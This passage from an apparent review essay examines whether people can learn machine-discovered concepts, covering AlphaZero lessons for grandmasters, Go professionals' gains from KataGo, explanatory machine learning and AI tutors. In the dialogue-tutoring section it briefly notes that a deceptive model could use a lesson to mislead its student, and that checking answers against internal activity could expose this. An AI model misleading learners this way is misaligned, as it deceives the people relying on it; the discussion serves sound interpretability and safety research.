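A private code is less of a danger with AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues did not train the teacher and the student to communicate, and the prototypes are real chess positions with the moves AlphaZero rates best. The mismatch in expectations is more worrying, because grandmasters have strong assumptions about chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of pieces than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who looks for a material gain in every example could miss what the examples have in common, even when they are enough to teach a network.

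A more humanlike student might make a better filter. One candidate is Maia, a family of chess networks that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020 to imitate online players at particular ratings. But the original versions imitate players rated between 1100 and 1900, far below grandmasters. Maia also predicts which moves people play, not how much they would improve after a few examples. Patil and colleagues fitted their model to data on how people learn, which is closer to what a teachability filter needs. Doing the same for chess would require data from many lessons with strong players.

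### Why a rejected concept may still be teachable

The filter tests one kind of lesson, in which the student sees a random selection of prototype positions all together. As the cut-off and red-object examples show, a teacher can often do far better by choosing examples carefully. Some candidates that failed might therefore have passed with better-chosen positions.

The order of a lesson can matter even more. In *Teaching with IMPACT*, Trimbach and Littman (2019) studied three families of concepts, including complicated logical formulas, that no efficient method can learn from random labelled examples, given standard cryptographic assumptions. They added a teacher who may hide examples but may not invent or relabel any. The teacher spends one round on each part of the formula, showing only the examples in which that part determines the final answer. The student learns each part as a simple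 concept and can build on it in later rounds.

Trimbach and Littman proved that simple students can learn all three families efficiently in this way. The student sees only what was already in the original examples, but the teacher's selection reveals how the concept is built. Their students were algorithms, so the result is little evidence of how fast a person would learn. But it shows that a concept can be practically impossible to learn from one format and manageable in another.

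However, this teacher has to know the parts of the formula, and a concept vector doesn't show what a concept's parts are. Someone would first have to work out which simpler ideas an AlphaZero concept builds on and which positions isolate each of them. The links to known concepts in Schut and colleagues' graph might be a starting point, but a link shows only that two concepts are related, not that one is part of the other.

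It is also unclear how well the filter predicts what people can learn, because all 13 concepts the grandmasters studied had passed it. To test the filter, researchers would have to teach players some rejected concepts too, without telling them which were which. If the players learned the rejected concepts equally well, the filter would be discarding concepts that people could use.

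## What players learned from machines: grandmasters, Go professionals and a laboratory game

Schut and colleagues divided the 13 concepts that had passed both filters among four grandmasters, who studied three or four each. In the first phase, the players saw four puzzles for each concept and chose a move in each without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept, and the researchers had split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random.

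Each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts those in the second phase twice. In the 2023 version of the paper, Schut and colleagues reported that the four players' scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. If both tests had the same number of puzzles, these percentages imply 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The 2025 version gives the actual counts, which are the same except that the fourth player's second test had 15 puzzles instead of 16.

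| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Nearly half of the improvement came from the first player, who started with a score of zero and so could not have done worse. The other three together went from solving about a third of their puzzles to solving about half.

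### A quiet move and a later sacrifice

A grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that combines a quiet preparatory move with a later sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept but two of the four new ones.

In one of the first four positions, White has to bring out a bishop. The grandmaster put it on a square near the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero moves the bishop further forward, where a black pawn can chase it away, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This detour draws the pawn away from where it would shelter Black's king after castling. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out with the better position. The same exchange would leave White losing if the pawn had not moved.

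In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves White's queen to a sensible square where it defends against a few threats. The move also prepares White to advance and sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Most players would avoid losing a pawn and exposing their king, but here the sacrifice gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed the idea and later called the pawn advance "not natural".

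A rough wording of the concept might be "look for a small improvement that makes an unsound sacrifice sound". This is too general for a player to know where to look, and Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. Whatever the grandmaster learned came mostly from the examples.

The players' scores stayed level on three of the 13 concepts and fell on two. Schut and colleagues list uneven puzzles and overthinking among the possible influences on the results. Overthinking could lower a player's score even if they had learned the concept. For example, a grandmaster who has just studied a series of surprising retreats and sacrifices might reject a simple capture as too obvious, even though it is AlphaZero's move and one they would have played before the lesson.

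### What eight puzzles per concept can show

Only one player studied each concept, so each result depends on one person and about eight puzzles. If the players had learned nothing and had a 25 percent chance of solving any puzzle, which was their average before the lesson, their score on a concept would still rise about a third of the time. Four or five of the 13 concepts would therefore show an improvement by luck. The players improved on eight, and the chance of at least that many improvements by luck is only about 4 percent. But on about one concept in 13, a player would also go from no correct answers to two or more by luck, which is what happened with the concept described above. The study is therefore fair evidence that the players improved overall, but weak evidence that they learned any particular concept.

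The 2025 version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. The average matches the published counts, which show 11 extra puzzles across 13 concepts, but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, tied on three and fell on two. The least varied set of changes that fits these counts is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three ties and two losses of one. That set gives a standard error of about 0.32, and any more varied set gives a larger one. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is still probably real, but the plausible range is about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept.

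Even a real gain might not come from the concepts. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be strange, and searched harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway. It would be better to test this with a control group that studies AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles from other concepts and then takes the same final test. The study included a comparison of this kind for the network students but not for the grandmasters.

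A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so an equally good alternative would have scored nothing. There was no later test of whether the players still knew the concepts after a month or used them in their own games. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary study and a proof of concept, which seems right. The lesson was also very limited, because the players could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see what was wrong with them, as Roycroft could with his endgame table.

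### Better moves in professional Go

Professional Go players have learned from machines in much larger numbers, though without a planned lesson. Superhuman programs became freely available in 2017, and professionals soon used them to study. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, one of the free programs, choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the player's. Their Decision Quality Index is

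DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 54 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 51, the index is 97.

The quality of play changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. In the team's statistical model, which compares players with themselves, the average move improved by about 0.6 points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up to about 18 points. Very roughly, a modern professional who started with a 50 percent chance of winning against an opponent still opening at the old standard would have a 68 percent chance by move 60. Professionals can't see this in their own results because their opponents have improved too.

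Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analyzed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals and also found an improvement after the first public release of a superhuman Go program. In both studies, a program judged the moves. If players picked up habits that KataGo shares with the programs they learned from, their scores would rise even where the new moves were no better. KataGo is so much stronger than any person that this probably explains only a small part of the rise.

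The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment in South Korea makes it much more likely. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that Go players with access to the new software improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, which could explain some of the difference.

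### Memorised sequences and better judgement

Transfer means applying a concept to new cases, but players could also have improved by memorising the programs' moves. In the first of several tests for memorisation, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves still improved after 2016. This does not rule out memorisation, because memorising KataGo's second choice or another program's top choice would also improve the remaining moves.

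Next they looked at moves 21 to 50, later in the opening. By move 21, 99 percent of games had left every sequence in the database, so a player could hardly have memorised the best reply to the whole position. Move quality still rose at this stage, and it also rose just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would have run out.

These two results are the best evidence that professionals gained some judgement they could apply to new positions. However, they do not rule out the possibility that players memorised sequences for individual corners. Go players study the corners of the board separately, so a position can be new as a whole even when one corner follows a sequence that both players know by heart.

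In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these corner sequences through professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most common pattern of the later years had almost never appeared before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7 percent. The combined share of the four most common patterns had stayed between 8 and 13 percent for 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 percent.

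Choi and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from about 200 equally common patterns to 20. Players also spent less time on these moves and more on the later game, as one would expect if they had prepared the corners at home. Much of what professionals learned from the machines about the opening was probably a small set of memorised sequences.

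The strongest players changed the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of the patterns started by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs do not explain their moves, only very skilled players can work out what the moves mean and how to continue. This fits the earlier point that a grandmaster needs a shorter lesson than a beginner. But players may use a pattern more often without understanding it, and top players may also spend more time with the software.

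### New moves and old openings

Shin and colleagues argue that players improved partly by becoming more willing to try new moves. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before and subtracted its number from 60 to get a Novelty Index, so a game that first departed from known sequences at move 10 scores 50. The index had tended to fall over the decades, because new sequences are harder to find as the collection of past games grows, but it rose sharply after 2016.

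The new moves also got better. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for its place in the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so new moves were only about 0.09 points worse.

The first new move in a game directly contributes very little to the overall improvement, because an extra half point on one move in 60 adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Novelty may matter more indirectly, if new moves lead to positions that players handle better, but Shin and colleagues leave whether novelty caused the improvement to future research.

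To check whether the novelty came from memorising, they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, as if these had been played before 2016. The trend hardly changed. The test is weak because 600,000 moves make up only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, and players may have studied many others.

Go games can become more novel even as players use fewer corner patterns, because a new game can combine standard corners in a new way. Ten popular patterns in four corners allow 10,000 combinations, even before counting the order of play.

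The changes look smaller when viewed over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the 1930s had tried many radically new ones. Beheim calls the influence of AI on opening moves modest and short-lived.

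His measure compares each period with the one before, so a low value means that openings have stabilized, whether or not players have returned to the old ones. The first two moves also leave out most of what Choi and colleagues measured, because a corner pattern takes eight moves. Professionals seem to have kept their broad choice of openings but changed the details that follow.

It is less clear what Go players learned from. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that observing an AI's reasoning processes helps people decide better. Modern Go software shows the continuations it considers and the winning chance it gives to each, so a player can look for the reason behind a move. The essayist Karlsson doubts that players use it this way. From what he has read in online forums, they mostly look for the moments where their winning chance suddenly dropped, so they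 can work on their worst mistakes. Another suggestion, from the discussion of his essay, is that players improve by going through huge numbers of positions without explanations. Forum posts are weak evidence about professionals, but if either suggestion is right, players could acquire a machine's concepts without being able to state them.

Some professionals may not be looking for concepts. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes players who train every day by copying KataGo's moves instead of developing their own style. It also reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choice more than 37 percent of the time. That is not a high rate compared with Shin and colleagues' data, which include moves played decades before KataGo existed and in which about 40 percent of all moves matched the program's. The two figures may cover different parts of the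 game.

### A strategy that outlasted its machine teachers

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can pass a machine's concept on to others who never see the machine, which the chess and Go studies do not show. The experiment used a simple game with 1,155 online participants.

The players made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes. Each link between nodes changed their score by between −50 and +400 points, and players saw only the links leading out of their current node. A cautious player could collect 200 points per move, for at most 10 × 200 = 2,000. To reach the links worth 400, a player had to take at least three losses of 50. A player who accepted those losses could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. Most people avoid early losses, so they rarely discover the larger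 gains that follow.

Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, all the players were people. In the other 15, three of the first-generation players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error, and everyone else was human. Training a machine took about five minutes, and in that time it could try vastly more networks than the six that people managed.

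Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, and tried each network themselves. Then they played four new networks, and the next generation could learn from recordings of their moves. The players did not know whether their teacher was a person or a machine. No participant saw the same network in more than one round, so copying a particular route was not enough.

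Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 percent of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy lasted through all the later generations in 9 of the 15 mixed populations. In the other 6, at least one person learned it from a machine, but it later died out.

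People who learned the strategy could often state it. When asked to write down their approach, about 30 to 50 percent of players in each later generation of the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the all-human populations did, except in the one that had found the strategy. The experiment therefore covers three of the tests of learning a concept: people applied it to new cases, many put it into words, and some passed it on.

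For the strategy to survive in a population, only some players in each generation had to score above 2,000. The mixed populations' average advantage fell from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 (plausible range 72 to 407) in the last. The largest possible gap between the two strategies is 650 points, so by the end probably only a minority used the better one consistently. That was enough to keep it going because later players could choose a high scorer as their teacher.

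### Three conditions for keeping a discovery

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's strategy can change how people solve problems if it meets three conditions:

- People rarely discover it by themselves.
- People can learn it and teach it to others.
- People can see that it works better than what they already do.

People don't need a machine to find a strategy that fails the first condition. A strategy that fails the second disappears or leaves people dependent on the machine. The third condition matters because learners have to know whom to copy. In a computer simulation, the team gave machine agents a discovery rate 1,000 times that of human agents. The machines raised later generations' rewards only when the strategy was hard for people to find but not too hard to pass on. If learners picked teachers at random, the machines made no lasting difference.

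Some strategies are thus ones that people could keep for generations but would hardly ever discover themselves. It is unknown how common such strategies are outside the laboratory, and the team had some trouble finding an example. In pilot experiments, people discovered the simpler strategies without help, while strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for them to learn and pass on.

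The strategy in the final experiment, "take the early losses, then collect the 400s", is so simple that a participant could have understood it in seconds. People missed it because they disliked losses and had only a few minutes to explore. With an hour to play, many might have found it. The result shows that an idea can be hard to discover and easy to learn, but it is little evidence about concepts that are hard to learn. In one respect, the experiment made learning harder than usual, because players could not pass on their written explanations. Some of the six populations that lost the strategy might have kept it if their members had been allowed to talk.

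### AlphaFold: knowledge that people use without learning

Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example of a discovery that people cannot preserve. AlphaFold is a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, far better than any person could. Researchers use its predictions but have not gained new intuitions about how proteins fold, so by the definitions used here they have learned none of its concepts. If every copy of the system disappeared, biologists would keep the predictions they had saved but could not make similar ones for new proteins.

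Brinkmann and colleagues add the words "not (yet)", rightly, because they did not test whether anyone could learn from AlphaFold. Biologists also have much less reason to try than Go players do. A professional cannot consult KataGo during a tournament game and has to rely on memory, while a biologist can run AlphaFold whenever they need a structure. People may therefore have learned more from Go programs than from AlphaFold partly because they have tried harder. To find out whether biologists can learn what AlphaFold has learned, someone would have to extract a concept from it, teach them the concept, and test them on proteins they had not seen.

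## Ways of teaching: rules, new words and dialogue

The grandmasters and Go professionals mostly had to work out a machine's concepts from its moves. A teacher could help them more by stating the concept as a rule, giving it a name, or answering their questions. Researchers have studied all three methods, but the evidence differs a great deal:

| Method | What the learner receives | What researchers have measured |
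|---|---|---|
| Rules | A short list of conditions, usually with worked examples | People's scores on new cases in simple games and puzzles |
| New words | A name for the concept, sometimes with a description | How language models respond to the name |
| Dialogue | Questions and explanations that depend on the learner's replies | People's test scores in ordinary school and university subjects |

### Rules and Michie's three kinds of machine learning

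In 1988, Michie divided machine learners into three kinds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a weak learner gets better at a task by learning from data, and a strong learner also puts what it has learned into an explicit symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner teaches the result to people, who then do better than they could have alone. AlphaZero by itself is only a weak learner, however well it plays, because nobody can read its concepts directly from the network.

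Testing for the third kind takes two groups of people. One group studies a set of examples, and the other also studies an explanation of what the machine learned from them. Both groups then work on new cases, and the difference is the explanatory effect:

explanatory effect = average score with the explanation − average score without it

Most of these tests use inductive logic programming (ILP), the family of methods that includes Muggleton's CIGOL. An ILP program receives examples and some background facts, then searches for logical rules that fit them. For instance, given a family tree with a few grandparents marked, it could learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents.

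In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues reported the first successful test. Participants could not reliably work out a concept about relations from examples alone, but they could apply the ILP program's definition to new cases. Like the strategy in Brinkmann and colleagues' game, the concept was hard to discover but easy to use. However, the researchers had chosen it, so it was new to the participants but not superhuman.

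### A correct rule that made players worse

Lun Ai, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, ran several further tests with Muggleton. *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) used noughts and crosses. Three early trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, partly because most adults already played it well. The team therefore disguised it as the Island Game, which has nine territories on three islands, each territory holding one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands correspond to three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses, and the resources correspond to the other five.

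An ILP program called MIPlain learned how the first player can win. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, the player completes a line.
- To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, the player makes a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and chooses it so that they can then win in two.

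The second rule works because the opponent can block only one pair and has no threat of their own. It also reduces how far the player has to look ahead. With four marks on the board, the player has five possible moves, the opponent has four replies to each, and the player then has three more moves, which makes 60 lines of play. A player who counts pairs has to examine only the five possible positions right after their own move.

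Participants answered 15 questions, five for each kind of win. They then studied nine practice positions with the correct answers and took a second test of 15 questions. One group also saw MIPlain's rules explained in words and pictures during practice. The main comparison covered 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

| Kind of position | Result for the group with explanations |
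|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant benefit |
| Win in two moves | Better than the group without them (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse after the lesson (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the explanations made no difference. Because the team tested three kinds of position, a standard correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. Only the harm would still be significant, so the evidence that explanations hurt is stronger than the evidence that they helped. The second test also reused the first 15 positions, rotated or flipped, so it was a fairly mild test of transfer. A separate student sample showed no clear effect, but that comparison had only seven people in one group and two in the other.

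Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to write down the strategy behind particular moves. For wins in two moves, only 2 of 37 answers from online participants with explanations gave the rule completely and clearly, compared with 1 of 33 from those without. Students did better, with 9 of 23 answers from those with explanations and 1 of 9 from those without. Nobody in any group gave the full rule clearly for wins in three moves. These figures probably understate what people could say, because the team mostly asked about moves that participants had got wrong or hesitated over. Still, they suggest that an explanation can improve people's choices without enabling most of them to state the rule.

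### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a more exact version of Michie's human window. To be useful to a person, a machine's rules must stay within two limits, one on the size of the rule set and one on the effort of applying it.

The first bound treats learning as a search through possible logic programs. A program consists of short clauses, each with a conclusion and a few conditions. Suppose there are m templates for a clause, p basic ideas to put into them, and at most j conditions per clause. If everyone in a group can grasp at most n clauses, the bound on the number of programs they can search is

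B = m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

The team conjectures that an explanation does harm if the machine's program belongs to a set larger than the learner's limit. Programs for the Island Game are built from four templates and two basic ideas, making a move and counting pairs, with at most two conditions per clause. Judging from the written answers, the team put the limit at two clauses for the online participants, which gives 4² × 2⁶ = 1,024 programs, and four for the students, which gives about a million. Winning in two moves takes two clauses, which is within both limits. Winning in three takes seven, which exceeds both and gives about 34 billion programs.

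Each clause takes five bits, so the limits are 10 bits for the online participants and 20 for the students, while the seven clauses need 35. A person could take in 35 bits in under four seconds, so the difficulty is in working out how the parts fit together, as it was with Shepard and his colleagues' small categories. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to partial learning. For example, a player who remembers only "make one pair" may make it in the wrong place and miss a win they would have found by ordinary looking ahead.

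The second bound concerns the effort of using a rule once someone has learned it. The team counts roughly one unit for every symbol a person has to keep track of and adds up the steps:

Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t), over every step t in running program P on problem q

Making one move in noughts and crosses takes 34 units by this measure. Posing the problem takes 12, because it involves the nine squares and three other symbols. The completed step takes 21, because it contains the board before and after the move, and recording success takes 1. An explanation should bring no benefit if running it takes at least as many units as a solution that uses the fewest basic ideas. The rule for winning in one move fails this test, since "complete a line" only repeats the rules of the game.

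The window fits the results for all three kinds of position, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same experiment it used to confirm the first bound. A proper test would set the limit in advance and use it to predict which rules will harm a new group. The second bound may also be a poor measure of human effort, because an experienced player might see two pairs at a glance even if describing them takes many symbols.

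### The order of lessons and the length of explanations

A rule that is too long to learn at once may be learnable in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with people who had no background in programming. Some learned to merge two sorted rows of objects into one before they practised sorting objects, using a balance scale to compare weights. Others had the lessons in the opposite order. Some people in each group were also given explanations of merging based on an ILP program's rules, but nobody was given an explanation of sorting.

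Merging is the main step in merge sort, which sorts objects in pairs, merges the pairs into sorted fours, and so on. Sorting eight objects this way takes at most 17 comparisons, while comparing every object with every other takes 28. People who learned merging first were better at sorting, and their methods showed that they had rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into smaller ones. Those who also had explanations of merging, which did not mention the sorting task, adapted their strategies further and performed better.

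Ai and colleagues suggest that an earlier lesson helps when it leaves the learner with fewer possible rules to search. By the formula for B, a lesson that adds a new idea does this only if the idea shortens the later rule enough to offset having more ideas to choose from at every step. For example, with four templates, two conditions per clause and two basic ideas, a seven-clause rule takes 35 bits. If a first lesson adds a third idea that shortens the rule to four clauses, the total falls to 27 bits. If the new idea saves only one clause, the total rises to about 41.

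Experts had written the templates for these explanations by hand and had to write new ones for every task. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to have language models write them. The concept being taught was a strategy for finding a fault by choosing the test that splits the possibilities most evenly. If any one of eight gates in a circuit might be faulty, a test that separates them into four and four gives 1 bit of information. A split into two and six gives 0.81 bits, and one and seven gives 0.54.

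An ILP program learned the strategy, and language models turned its rules into plain English. Other language models then scored the explanations. They rated explanations produced this way above the handwritten templates from the earlier game and sorting studies, although those templates had helped people learn. Human experts checked the highest-scoring explanations for errors and chose which to use in the trial.

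The trial divided 144 participants into three groups. Forty studied circuits without explanations, 62 with the language models' explanations, and 42 with short explanations by experts. All then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those given the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those given none, while the language models' explanations made no difference. This result is only suggestive, because the analysis was exploratory and a single question is a poor measure of ability. Ai and colleagues note that the experts kept to the core rule for making a decision, whereas the language models produced longer and more structured text.

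The study used models from early 2025 or before, and models from late 2026 may well write better lessons. The mismatch between the ratings and the outcome matters more. Anyone who uses a language model to choose between explanations should first check that its choices predict what people learn.

### New words for machine concepts

MIPlain's rules rely heavily on one word, "pair", which the researchers supplied. There may be no such word for a superhuman concept, which is part of why Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new ones.

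They argue for new words partly to avoid false familiarity. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the network's concept matches the human one. An unfamiliar label would remind them to find out how the two differ. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat", so people can use a concept in sentences that its inventor never thought of.

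Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any new concept, but say that the description could be too long and cumbersome to use. Their case for new words is therefore about convenience more than possibility. If a concept takes 200 words to describe and comes up 50 times, describing it every time takes 10,000 words, while defining a name once and then using it takes 250. A name also makes the concept easier to hold as one chunk and build on, but it does little to shorten the first lesson, because the learner still has to understand the original 200 words. Hewitt and colleagues also say that being able to refer to a concept does not guarantee understanding it.

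The proposed method, neologism learning, teaches a new word to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers add a word with its own embedding and put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then adjust only those numbers until the model responds in the desired way:

minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻) over the new word's embedding

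Here x is a request containing the word, y⁺ is a response that shows the concept, and y⁻ is one that doesn't. The loss L is low when the model favours y⁺. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, new words for seven simple concepts, including brevity, flattery and wrong answers. They used 2,100 training examples for each concept. For one concept, the training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, while Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9. The new word closed 98 percent of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. Across all seven concepts, the words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap, although the word for long answers closed only 36 percent.

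### When a model describes its own new word

Gemma could also partly describe what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. It described answers of the type the researchers had trained to be wrong as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Such a description could be made up, so the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and checked whether Gemma still behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. To get fuller descriptions, they asked Gemma 12 questions about each word and had a larger model summarise the replies. These summaries closed 83 percent of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves. Gemma's best single-word synonyms closed only 39 percent.

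These descriptions would be an easy way to get a concept out of a machine if people could learn from them too. But a description can work on a model and still mislead a person. One of Gemma's synonyms for its single-sentence word was "lack". When the team requested "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "short". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

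Even a readable description can score well for the wrong reason. The summary for wrong answers recommended replying with a random word or a string of characters. It closed 127 percent of the gap, so the answers scored as more wrong than the training examples. A reader would learn one way of being wrong, but not necessarily the kind the examples shared.

Neither paper reports teaching one of these words to a person, so neither shows that people can learn superhuman concepts this way. Most of the words stand for things that people already understand, but two come closer to being machine concepts. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the responses that Gemma rated highest. When asked for responses that were "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. The later paper has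 a word for responses to which the stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time with this word, compared with 28 percent when it was given five examples instead.

The second result shows that one model can learn another's preference when people have no ready description of it. Researchers could test whether people can do the same by showing them examples and Gemma's description of the word, then asking them to predict which of two new responses Gemini would assign a higher probability.

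### Dialogue that adapts to the learner

Unlike rules and descriptions, which are the same for every reader, a tutor can find out what a particular student has misunderstood. Kim and colleagues propose using language models as tutors of this kind, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model takes the initiative in a conversation of several turns, works out what the person knows, and uses this to help them understand the model. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess tutor notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept, "super_chess_37", through puzzles at the edge of the player's understanding, and the player can ask questions along the way.

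A tutor that adapts to the player could make lessons much shorter. Suppose a player has one of eight possible misunderstandings about a position. A fixed lesson has to address all eight, but a tutor can identify the player's misunderstanding with three well-chosen yes-or-no questions and correct only that one. This is especially useful for strong players, whose assumptions are hard to list in advance.

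Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, which makes it an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation. A deceptive model could also use the lesson to mislead its student. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect a model's internals directly. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internal activity. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with effects that the researchers can observe.

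An honest tutor can also be wrong, because models often can't explain why they do well at something, much as native speakers produce fluent sentences without being able to state the grammar. The problem is worse for AlphaZero, which doesn't use language. A separate language model would have to explain its moves, and might give a false reason that sounds right to a grandmaster. Testing whether students can find AlphaZero's moves in new positions, rather than whether they can repeat the tutor's explanation, would catch some of these errors.

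Teaching by dialogue is hard to evaluate because the student's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one. Researchers can still assign people at random to a conversation or a fixed text and compare their average scores, but it is much harder to work out which part of the conversation helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for students in early tests, which would be fast and cheap. One reason for caution is that models' judgements of explanations failed to predict what people would learn in the 2025 trial by Ai and colleagues, although those models were not playing students.

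The proposal includes no experiment on people, but controlled studies have tested AI tutors in ordinary subjects. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported in 2025 that physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. Teachers had given the tutor worked solutions to the problems. This result may not carry over to superhuman chess concepts, because researchers could give a tutor AlphaZero's moves but not a reliable explanation of them.

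### Confidence without transfer

A fluent explanation can leave people believing they have learned a concept when they can't apply it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Someone who reads a clear explanation and moves on doesn't test their understanding in this way.

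Language models can make the problem worse by doing the work for the student. In a trial published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without help from GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without AI. In a later exam, where nobody had the chatbot, they scored 17 percent lower, yet they did not think they had learned less. Another version of the chatbot gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away the answer. It raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely removed the harm in the exam, but students who used it did no better there than those without AI.

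These students were learning standard mathematics, so an exam could reveal what they had missed. A student of a superhuman concept cannot check with a human expert, and the only authority may be the machine that gave the explanation. Researchers can measure whether a lesson has left learners overconfident by asking how confident they are in each answer on new cases. A learner who is 80 percent confident on average but right only 55 percent of the time is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Overconfidence would be especially harmful in supervisors such as the operators at Hoogovens, who had to decide when to override a computer. Before a bad lesson, they would know that they did not understand the computer, but afterwards they might confidently overrule it when it was right.

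## Image and network features that people cannot name

A teacher needs some description of a concept to state a rule, coin a word or answer a student's questions, but networks respond reliably to some features that nobody could describe when researchers first noticed them. The clearest cases come from medical images, where patient records show that a network is right even though no doctor can see how it reached its answer.

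### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

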